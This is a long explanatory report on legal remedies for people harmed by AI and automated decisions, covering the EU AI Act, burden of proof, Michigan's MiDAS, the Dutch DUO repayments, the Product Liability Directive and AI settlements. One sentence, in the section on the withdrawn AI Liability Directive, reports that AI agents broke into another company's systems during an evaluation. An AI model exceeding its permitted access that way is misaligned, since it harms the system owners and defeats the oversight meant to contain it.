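Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments did not change it, and provisions they did not address kept their original dates, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). But a private employer has two arguments for refusing a request in December 2026. First, the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the employer can say that no high-risk system exists yet. Second, it can cite the amended Article 111, under which the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if the design later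 changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The applicant can reply that lawmakers postponed particular sections but not this right, which would make little sense if the right could not yet apply to anything. But the wording seems to favour the employer, so until a court rules on it, she would do better to make her request under the GDPR.

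### Proving harm and cause

Even with an explanation, the applicant must usually show that the tool treated her unlawfully and that she lost something as a result. The Working Group says harm is also hard to document and quantify, and it recommends that States shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to businesses and public authorities.

The burden of proof can decide whether claims succeed. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60 of 100 women who apply, but only 40 of 100 equally qualified men. If bias explains the difference, 20 of the 60 women failed because of it and the other 40 would have failed anyway. Without the tool's records, nobody can tell which 20. Each rejected woman has a one-in-three chance of being among them, so a court that requires her to prove that bias more likely than not caused her rejection would dismiss all 60 claims. If the employer instead had to prove that bias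 did not cause each rejection, and could not, all 60 would succeed.

The main objection to the proposal is that, on the same figures, 40 women would receive redress for a loss that the bias did not cause. Shifting the burden could also be unfair to a small employer that cannot inspect the model it bought. Businesses also argue that easier claims discourage useful technology. A similar proposal, the EU's draft AI Liability Directive, would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

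The objection is weaker if the companies can investigate. Rescoring the 60 applications with the bias removed could identify the 20 women, and only the employer and its suppliers have what they need to do that. A sensible compromise would shift the burden of proof to the company once the claimant has produced some evidence, but only on questions the company is better placed to answer. The applicant would still have to prove her own losses, since she has the payslips and bills.

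EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer in some cases. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the EU court considered a pay system so opaque that nobody could see why one worker earned more than another. It ruled that once a woman showed that women's average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also makes some claims over defective software easier to prove.

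Equality bodies may also be able to help with evidence. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks compliance with the Act. The applicant has no such power. Companies do not have to prepare most of the documents on hiring tools until December 2027.

### Courts, public bodies and company channels

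A claimant can turn to courts, other public bodies, or channels run by companies and industries. A court can award money, forbid a practice and compel the defendant to produce evidence. But a lawyer may cost more than a single claimant can hope to win. Group claims can spread the cost, as in the class action over Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme.

Regulators, ombudsmen and equality bodies are usually cheaper to use and can investigate on a complainant's behalf. The Working Group finds that existing mechanisms often lack resources and enforcement powers, though a few States have begun to set up specialised digital rights units. It notes that the Netherlands has created independent oversight of algorithmic decisions.

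Article 85 of the AI Act offers a complaint of this kind. Any natural or legal person with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. This includes public interest organisations, although the Working Group criticised the Act for not letting them complain. The greater weakness is that the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervisory work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a payment or a new decision. It has applied since August 2026, but a complaint about a hiring tool will have little legal basis until the main duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

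Some complaints can also lead to action by the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. It supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can act on an Article 85 complaint, order a company to explain its system and make it keep relevant documents. Any fine goes to the EU budget. According to Recital 170 of the Act, EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems. Someone who wants money or her job application reopened therefore has to rely on those laws.

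Article 14 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI would require countries that join to ensure accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI systems. They would also have to ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. These duties are limited because the remedies clause applies only so far as a country's other international obligations require remedies, and it must be consistent with domestic law.

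The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, according to Thomas Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories in late October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified it. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, so the convention cannot be in force in December 2026. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which suggests that the convention will add little for people harmed by companies there.

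Companies' own complaint channels can be the quickest route, but their quality varies. Principle 31 sets out criteria for complaint mechanisms outside the courts. The last criterion applies only to company-level mechanisms. The table applies the criteria to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020 to review decisions, many of them automated, about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the Oversight Board measures up |
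|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust it, and it answers for its fairness | Meta funds it through a trust but has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts |
| Accessible | People know about it and can use it | Users pay nothing, but very few appeals receive a decision |
| Predictable | It has a clear procedure and timetable | It publishes its rules and deadlines but chooses its cases |
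| Equitable | Complainants have fair access to information and advice | It can question Meta, while users know far less about the software |
| Transparent | It keeps the parties informed and reports on its performance | It publishes reasoned decisions and regular reports |
| Rights-compatible | Its outcomes respect human rights | It applies human rights standards but cannot award compensation |
| Continuous learning | It draws lessons to prevent future harm | It makes recommendations that Meta can reject |
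| Engagement and dialogue | It consults the people it is for | Meta consulted widely on its design, and it invites public comments |

One of the Board's first cases concerned an Instagram post from Brazil that used pictures of bare breasts to illustrate symptoms of breast cancer. An automated system removed the post in October 2020, although the company's rules allowed it. Meta, then called Facebook, restored the post after the Board selected the case. The Board still issued a decision, recommending that the company tell users when automation had removed their posts and allow appeals to a human reviewer. Restoring the post was restitution for the user, and the recommendations may have prevented similar harm to many others. But by the end of 2021 users had submitted more than a million appeals, and the Board had decided 20 cases.

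Channels for other kinds of AI decision are harder to judge. The Working Group praises the consultancy Accenture for giving staff and other stakeholders a clear procedure for raising concerns about AI, but does not report any complaints or their outcomes. Such a procedure may be accessible and predictable but still leave people who use it without redress.

### Turning a decision into redress

The Dun & Bradstreet customer had already won in Austria before the case reached the EU court. The data protection authority had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose information, and a federal court had found that it breached the GDPR. But the Vienna city authority, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, so the customer had to go back to court to compel an explanation.

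Hopkins and colleagues argue that redress in an AI supply chain depends on consensus and achievability. Consensus means that the necessary parties agree to a remedy or someone effectively compels them to accept it. Achievability means that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible for those parties. A court could make the employer reconsider the rejected applicant and stop using the tool. But it could not usefully order the employer to remove the bias from a model that only the developer can retrain, and the developer may be in another country and outside the case.

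They illustrate the problem with an invented example. A company updates its software for transcribing doctors' speech, and the new version makes more mistakes with some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. Those mistakes enter patients' records, where a second company's model uses them to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predictions get worse, doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model. The second company loses business because of a change it may not know about, while the faulty transcription software stays in use.

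Who can repair the fault depends partly on how the market is organised. If the hospital buys each product separately, it can switch to another sepsis model, but the replacement may use the same faulty records. If one company supplies everything, it can trace and fix the fault more easily, but it has little incentive to admit responsibility or pay compensation, and it can blame how the hospital used the product. This case is hypothetical, so it does not show how often redress fails for these reasons.

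Companies that buy AI systems can address part of the problem before anyone is harmed. The Working Group suggests that they use their purchasing power to require AI suppliers to provide redress or cooperate in it, and that they act together when one customer has too little influence. A contract clause requiring this could bring the vendor and developer into the remedy for the rejected applicant, even though she has no contract with either.

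## Restitution and rehabilitation

Restitution means that the organisation gives back the money, job, account or licence it wrongly took. This can be quick for one person, but an automated system can repeat a mistake across thousands of cases and pass the results to other organisations, which makes those results much harder to reverse.

### Reversing an automated decision

A full reversal has five steps.

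1. Find everyone affected. The organisation has to search for every decision that the faulty rule or model influenced, including those that nobody appealed.
2. Cancel those decisions. Switching the system off prevents new mistakes but leaves the old debts and refusals in force.
3. Return the money with interest. If an agency took €4,700 in 2016 and returns €4,700 in 2026, the person has in effect given it a free ten-year loan. At 3% a year, compounded, the agency would owe about €6,300.
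4. Restore the lost status and whatever depended on it. A driver whose account a delivery platform reopens also needs her old customer rating back, or she may get worse jobs than before.
5. Correct every record that copied the error.

Organisations can easily neglect the copied records, because they sit in other people's files.

### How a false fraud flag spreads

In an invented example, a benefits agency's software wrongly flags a laid-off worker as having committed fraud and owing $6,000. She wins her appeal a year later and the agency deletes the flag, but by then several other organisations hold records based on it.

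| Who holds a record | What it contains | What happens if the agency only deletes its flag |
|---|---|---|
| Debt collector | A $6,000 debt | The collector keeps demanding payment |
| Tax office | An instruction to seize her tax refund | She loses the next refund too |
| Employer | An order to deduct money from her wages | The deductions continue |
| Housing agency | A fraud marker from a data-sharing scheme | Her housing application fails |
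| Credit bureau | The $6,000 debt and two missed car payments | Lenders still see both |

The law can help people correct copies of wrong data that have been passed to others. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders and other regular suppliers of credit data to notify the credit bureau promptly when they find that they sent it wrong information. These duties work only if the organisation kept a record of where it sent the data.

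The missed car payments are harder to fix. She missed them because the agency had taken her wages, but the entry is accurate, so a right to correct false data may not remove it. The agency could give her a letter explaining the cause, and lenders could agree to disregard missed payments from that year. Without an arrangement like this, she could still fail a credit check after winning her appeal.

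### Michigan's MiDAS system

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. The state later acknowledged that no person had checked the system's conclusions and that MiDAS had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The often-cited 93% error rate came from an initial review. The lower rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped, although those cases may have differed in other ways, and nearly half of their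 findings were still wrong.

The agency stopped making purely automated fraud findings in September 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*. It was still collecting alleged debts based on the computer's mistakes 16 months later, when a federal judge ordered it to stop on 11 January 2017 (Watson and Corrigan, 2017, *Judge orders Michigan to stop collections relating to alleged unemployment insurance fraud*). By July 2017 the state had returned more than $16 million, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2017), and the planned total rose to $20.8 million.

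The refunds left much of the damage unrepaired. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, had cars repossessed or went bankrupt. They were still failing credit checks years later. Many spent their refunds on the lawyers they had needed to contest the accusations.

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued in 2015 over the seizure of wages and tax refunds without due process. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited their case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, to people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, because Michigan law gave claimants only six months to act. In July 2022 the court held that people can claim money from the state for breaches of their constitutional rights. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that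 the court made exceptions where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government, or where another branch has already provided an adequate remedy.

The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement on 29 January 2024. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that about $13.2 million remained for claimants after legal fees and other costs. Of this, $8.8 million was for economic losses, and each claimant would receive an amount linked to the sum seized plus a flat $1,139. The other $4.4 million was for hardships such as bankruptcy and eviction, with awards averaging $4,131 for 969 people.

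The judge called this "a 100 percent settlement or better". That is fair for the money the state seized, but $4,131 is not enough to replace a lost house. The settlement also reached few of the people accused through MiDAS. The agency initially put the number accused at 40,000 or more, but only 8,205 people were eligible for the settlement, and 3,206 of them filed a claim. Most eligible people therefore got nothing from it, although some may have received earlier refunds.

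### The Dutch student grant repayments

The Dutch government repaid students without waiting for them to file claims. Its student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. To catch those who secretly lived at home, DUO gave students risk points based on their age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Staff used the resulting list to choose whom to investigate, and contractors visited those students' homes. According to the education ministry, Ministerie van OCW, the software followed fixed rules and used no AI.

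A follow-up study by the research organisation Algorithm Audit found that the software labelled students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then selected them for home visits six times as often. The government concluded in March 2024 that this was indirect discrimination, in which apparently neutral criteria disadvantage some groups without good reason.

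On 11 November 2024 the education minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from these checks between 2012 and June 2023. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) estimates that this affects about 10,000 students and will cost €47 million, or €4,700 each on average, plus €14 million for administration. The decision covers students whose appeals had failed and those who never appealed.

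The repayment does not depend on whether a student lived away from home. The minister reasoned that the discriminatory selection made the evidence from the home visits unlawful, so a court would probably refuse to consider it. A court in Overijssel had already refused to consider such evidence on 29 October 2024. DUO had no other evidence against the students and could no longer collect any, since nobody can now check where a student was living in 2014. Without evidence, the decisions could not stand and DUO had no legal basis for keeping the money.

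Some students who cheated will get their money back, which the minister admitted was socially undesirable. Some politicians objected more strongly when the government later added damages. *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026) called for parliament to limit those damages to students whom DUO had wrongly labelled as fraudsters.

The minister's position is stronger on the repayments. To exclude the cheats, DUO would have to rely on the unlawful evidence or make thousands of former students prove where they lived a decade ago, and honest students who had thrown away their rental contracts would lose their repayments. The objection is stronger against the damages, because a student who lived at home was never entitled to the larger grant. But such a student may still have suffered discrimination and an unlawful search of his home, which are wrongs whether or not he cheated.

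Nakeya Brown received nothing from the Michigan settlement because an administrative judge had ruled that she left her job voluntarily and so did not qualify for unemployment benefit. She told the settlement judge that the state had seized her tax refund in April 2015, after the cut-off date. She disputed the earlier ruling, but the settlement judge had no power to change it.

DUO's repayments have been slow. The minister planned to start with about €200,000 for a first group, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). DUO began working through the revised decisions in September 2025, starting with the simpler files, and expects to finish in 2028, so a student it fined in 2012 could wait 16 years for repayment. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) explains that some students are behind on debts to DUO, some have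 already won part of their case, and some have left no current contact details.

DUO will also make the missing payments to students who lost the larger grant but stayed registered at the address it checked. Some of them will receive an energy allowance from 2023 as well, because the corrected decision makes them eligible. But a student who gave up her room because the wrongful decision left her unable to afford the rent does not meet the registration condition.

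Interest is included in a later damages offer, which the government announced on 2 April 2026. Under Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), students who had to pay fines or return grants can accept €2,000 plus statutory interest if they give up any further claim. They can instead ask DUO to assess their individual losses, but then they lose the standard offer and may end up with less. About 12,000 others, whom inspectors visited but who faced no financial consequences, can receive €500.

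DUO tested the same method on up to 4,000 students between 2009 and 2012 but no longer has precise records of who they were, so they have to come forward themselves. Ergin (2026), in *Motie van het lid Ergin*, asked the government to let students see the records DUO did keep on them, which would help them check whether a false suspicion is still on file.

### Returning a loss or removing a gain

Lawyers use "restitution" in two senses. In human rights law it means giving the victim back what she lost. In private law it often means making the wrongdoer hand over what it gained, even if the victim lost less or nothing. The two amounts are the same when money moves from the victim to the wrongdoer, as when an agency seizes a $1,000 tax refund.

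The wrongdoer's gain and the victim's loss can also differ widely. If MiDAS led the state to seize $3,000 from a family that then lost $80,000 in a foreclosure, making the state give back the $3,000 would leave the family $80,000 short. If a company instead copies a million people's photographs without permission and earns €2 million from a face-recognition model, most of those people have lost no money. A loss-based remedy might give them nothing beyond the deletion of their pictures, while a gain-based one could give them €2 each, assuming all the profit came from the photographs. An order to delete the model would remove the company's gain without compensating anyone.

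The victim's loss is usually a better starting point for redress than the organisation's gain, because it reflects what the victim needs. Removing the gain is useful when losses are small or hard to prove, and it stops an organisation from profiting from its own breach. It also helps to explain the DUO repayments. A student who had cheated lost no grant he was entitled to, but the State had still taken money from him without a valid decision.

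### What nobody can give back

Some losses cannot be reversed. The Michigan claimants waited almost nine years for their settlement, and no payment can give back those years or undo a bankruptcy during them. A rejected applicant usually cannot be given a job that has gone to someone else, because dismissing the new employee would harm a person who did nothing wrong. The employer can offer the applicant the next vacancy, but she will have missed the experience and promotions that the first job might have brought.

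If an automated system leaks an intimate image, the company can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it cannot delete copies on strangers' phones or make people forget what they saw. Partial restitution like this is still worthwhile, because each website that deletes the image reduces the number of people who will see it. If an automated system contributes to a death, restitution to the person who died is impossible, and the family can receive only other forms of redress.

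### Rehabilitation

Rehabilitation helps people recover from harms that remain after a wrongful decision is reversed. Someone who is depressed or has to negotiate with a landlord may need counselling, debt advice or legal help as well as a refund, and often needs it before the refund arrives. If the Michigan claimants had received free legal help with their first appeals, more of them could have kept their tax refunds.

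The DUO scheme includes one rehabilitation measure, which is independent legal help for students deciding whether to accept the scheme's standard offer. The government has set aside €4 million for this out of an expected €80 million. Ministerie van OCW says that the help will support recognition and recovery, but it also protects the State, because courts could invalidate settlements that students signed without understanding them. Many students told the government that the penalties had caused mental health problems, for which the scheme provides money but no treatment.

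The ministry also invited about 5,000 students to discuss their experiences, but only 83 took part, in eleven meetings around the country. Officials learned from the students and changed how inspectors carry out home visits, but the meetings were not a form of care. The minister considered the meetings and DUO's usual channels sufficient and did not set up a separate contact point for those affected.

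After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, municipalities offered the parents help with money, housing, health, family life and work. Such broad help suits this kind of harm, since a parent in debt may also be facing eviction and be too ill to work.

It is too early to know whether DUO's legal help works, because the government planned to start handling damages only after the summer of 2026. The government intends to monitor progress, costs and satisfaction, and to evaluate the scheme when it ends, which may not be until 2030. Satisfaction scores would measure whether students liked the service. To learn whether it helped them recover, the government would also have to follow their debts and health over time, and compare students who used it with similar students who did not.

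## Compensation: which losses are paid for and how they are valued

An employer that has already filled a job can still pay a wrongly rejected applicant what she would have earned in it. In principle compensation matches the loss, but while some losses can be documented with receipts, others, such as humiliation, have no market price. Legal systems also exclude certain kinds of loss altogether, so someone can prove that software harmed her and still recover nothing.

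### Six kinds of loss

| Loss | Example | Usual way of valuing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money | A family borrows because an agency wrongly stopped its benefit | Bills, payslips and bank statements, plus interest |
| Bodily or psychological injury | A medical app recommends an overdose | Treatment costs and lost earnings, plus a sum for pain |
| Distress | A false fraud accusation causes months of worry | A sum that rises with severity and duration |
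| Loss of a chance | A hiring tool removes a good applicant before the interviews | The value of the opportunity times the probability of getting it |
| Injury to dignity or equality | A tenant-scoring tool disadvantages Black applicants | A band of past awards, a statutory amount or the judge's discretion |
| Loss of control over data | A stranger copies millions of social media profiles | A small flat sum, or nothing |

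Financial loss is the easiest kind to value, but courts usually do not compensate losses that are too remote from the wrong. A family whose benefits were stopped by mistake is much more likely to recover late fees on its rent than the profits of a business it had planned to start.

In injury claims, judges add a sum for pain to the measurable costs. Pain has no market price, so they base the sum on earlier awards for similar injuries. Compensation for psychological injury usually requires a diagnosis. Upset without one counts as distress, for which some courts award little or nothing. When someone dies, relatives can typically claim funeral costs and the financial support they have lost, so awards are low for the death of a child who earned nothing. English law adds a fixed bereavement payment for a few close relatives, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020.

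British employment tribunals use three bands to set compensation for injured feelings in discrimination cases. For claims filed in the year from April 2025, the bands ran from £1,200 for the least serious cases to £60,700 for the most serious, and tribunals could award more in exceptional cases.

Courts disagree most about compensation for harms involving personal data. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a case about copied Facebook profiles that losing control of personal data is itself damage under the GDPR, and suggested about €100 in compensation. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim under an older British law that sought the same sum for each of some four million iPhone users. The court required evidence of what each person had suffered.

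The classic English case on lost chances, *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), also involved a selection process. A theatre manager had failed to give an actress a fair opportunity to attend the last round of a contest, in which 50 finalists competed for 12 acting jobs. Nobody could know whether she would have won one, but the Court of Appeal upheld the jury's award of £100 for the lost chance.

### Valuing one rejected application

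Suppose the applicant whom the hiring tool rejected over the gap in her CV earns €32,000 a year. The job paid €40,000, and she would probably have stayed for three years. If she had passed, she would have been one of ten equally strong candidates interviewed for two posts, so her chance of being hired was 20%.

Her lost salary gain is €8,000 a year for three years, or €24,000, and 20% of that is €4,800. If the court adds €3,000 for the discrimination, she receives €7,800. The next table shows how the total changes with the facts and the legal rule.

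| Situation | Lost earnings | Discrimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €4,800 | €3,000 | €7,800 |
| She finds an equally well-paid job after one year | €1,600 | €3,000 | €4,600 |
| She was the strongest candidate, with a 60% chance | €14,400 | €3,000 | €17,400 |
| 20% chance, but the court pays only if she would probably have been hired | €0 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| 60% chance under the same all-or-nothing rule | €24,000 | €3,000 | €27,000 |

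The applicant's compensation for discrimination is the same whether or not she would have got the job, because the tool treated her unfairly either way. German law caps this compensation at three months' pay, €10,000 in this example, for applicants whom the employer would not have hired anyway. The EU Court of Justice accepted such a cap in *Draehmpaehl* (1997), but only for those applicants.

Valuing chances could also help when bias caused 20 of 60 women's rejections but nobody can prove which 20. If the employer paid each of the 60 a third of the full amount, it would pay the same total as if it had fully compensated the right 20, and so would bear the true cost of its tool. But the 20 women rejected because of bias would receive only a third of what they were owed, and the rest would go to the other 40. Courts have generally been more willing to value a lost opportunity than to award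 a fraction of a claim to reflect doubt about who or what caused the harm. The applicant avoids that difficulty if the employer has to disclose that she would have passed without the gap in her CV.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

People injured by software in the EU will soon have a stronger claim. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones. An AI system launched earlier could still come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, even by an update or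 its own continuous learning, because the modification makes it a new product.

Some countries are late in putting the directive into national law. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive normally cannot impose duties on private companies until national law does, so an injured Austrian might have to rely on the old rules or claim damages from the State for its delay.

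The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. Information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book is not liable under the directive for bad advice in the book.

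Chatbots fall close to that boundary because their output is text. A US judge faced a similar problem in a May 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI. According to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. European courts may have to draw the same line, which will be difficult when the alleged defect is the model's tendency to produce harmful replies.

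An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for what the product does, so it cannot easily plead that the harm was unforeseeable.

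A claimant can seek compensation from the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component and any company that puts its own brand on the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also seek it from the importer. Each liable company owes the full amount and can then seek a contribution from the others, so none can avoid paying by referring the claimant to another. The companies cannot limit their liability by contract, and national law cannot cap it.

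The directive covers three types of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

Compensation must cover every financial loss that follows from this damage, such as medical bills and lost income. It covers pain and suffering only to the extent that national law allows. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears.

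#### How a claimant can prove a defect

Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses starts recommending too much after an update. A user collapses, pays €1,500 for treatment and loses €4,000 in wages. Her hospital records and the app's recommendations, which she saved, make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for the update, in a form she can understand. It can restrict who sees the documents to protect trade secrets.

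The court must presume that the app was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Dangerously low blood sugar is typical of an insulin overdose, so she should recover her €5,500, plus compensation for pain if her country allows it.

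A further presumption applies when a claim remains excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, for instance because the product uses machine learning. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The presumption matters most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. But the directive does not define "likely", and the company can rebut any of the presumptions, so judges will decide how much the rule helps.

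Manufacturers keep several defences. A company can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product left its control, unless the defect came from software updates it supplied or safety updates it failed to supply. It can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for certain products. AI developers will probably use this argument often. The standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could obtain, so a developer cannot use its own failure to test as an excuse.

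If a hacker exploits a weakness in a defective product, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. The manufacturer may owe less if the victim was also at fault, for example by not installing an update. Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

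#### What the directive leaves out

None of this compensates the rejected applicant for her lost salary or unequal treatment, because discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive. If the rejection made her clinically ill, she could try to claim for the illness, but she would have to persuade a court that a biased score is a safety defect.

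The exclusion of financial loss will matter more as people let AI agents spend and invest for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money. The same article reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its agent.

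The reason for the limit is that a faulty model could cause small financial losses to millions of people and businesses, and strict liability for all of them might make some useful products uninsurable. The directive leaves other laws intact, so a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination and a bank customer can still rely on contract or consumer law. But many of the most common harms from automated decisions, such as refused loans, rejected applications and stopped benefits, fall outside the directive, which is the EU's most claimant-friendly compensation law.

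### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered part of this gap. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, which could include discrimination claims, but it would not have made any new kind of loss recoverable. Courts would have presumed a causal link in some cases and could have ordered disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

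The argument resumed in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wanted a new law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet.

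Kokalari reasonably warns against adding rules before companies have applied the existing ones. That does not answer the case for compensation, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI and gives injured people no right to payment. Van Sparrentak's demand about testing addresses a gap in the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only individuals and may not cover a model still in testing, since the model may not yet have reached the market or entered service. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed this and other gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who supports new liability rules.

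Bringing back the old proposal would help the rejected applicant only modestly, because EU discrimination law can already shift the burden of proof to the employer. She would gain more from the disclosure rules, which could let her see how the tool had treated other people.

### What courts and companies have paid

The best-known AI cases show how much the sum depends on the type of loss.

| Case | Total | Per person | Loss | Liability |
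|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2024 | C$812 | C$812 | An overpaid air fare | A tribunal held the airline liable |
| SafeRent, 2024 | $2.275 million | A share of $1.175 million | Alleged housing discrimination | Not admitted |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1.5 billion | About $3,000 per book, often shared with a publisher | Copyright infringement | Not admitted |
| Character.AI and Google, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Alleged deaths and psychological harm | Not admitted in the court filings |

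After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not cover a loss like Moffatt's because it was purely financial.

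SafeRent sells landlords a score that predicts how reliable a tenant will be. Two Black women in Massachusetts, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued the company, arguing that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers because it counted credit history but not the voucher. The settlement provided $1.175 million for affected applicants, less administrative costs, and $1.1 million for their lawyers. SafeRent also agreed to change how it scores voucher holders.

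#### The Anthropic authors' settlement

The largest settlement, in a case against Anthropic, was not based on anyone's actual loss. Three authors sued the company, which develops the AI model Claude, for copying their books without permission. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training AI on legally acquired books was fair use but downloading books from pirate libraries was not, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The case then continued as a class action over the piracy alone.

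US copyright law lets the owners of registered works claim statutory damages, from $750 per work for ordinary infringement up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 books in the class action against Anthropic, that range came to between $362 million and $72 billion. The $1.5 billion settlement was four times the minimum. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that some authors objected that this was too little. The court replied that they might have lost at trial, and that a multi-billion-dollar verdict could have run into constitutional limits.

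The fixed rate spared authors from proving how many sales they had lost, but it also determined who was paid. Many of the about seven million copies Anthropic had reportedly downloaded were duplicates, but the class also left out books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Their authors got nothing from the settlement, some because their publishers had failed to register the books. They keep their right to sue, but without timely registration they would have to prove their actual losses or Anthropic's profits.

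The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up only claims about past copying, and can still sue over the text its models produce. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that the company had used the files to train Claude, but the Authors Guild reports that Anthropic said no commercially released model was trained on those two collections.

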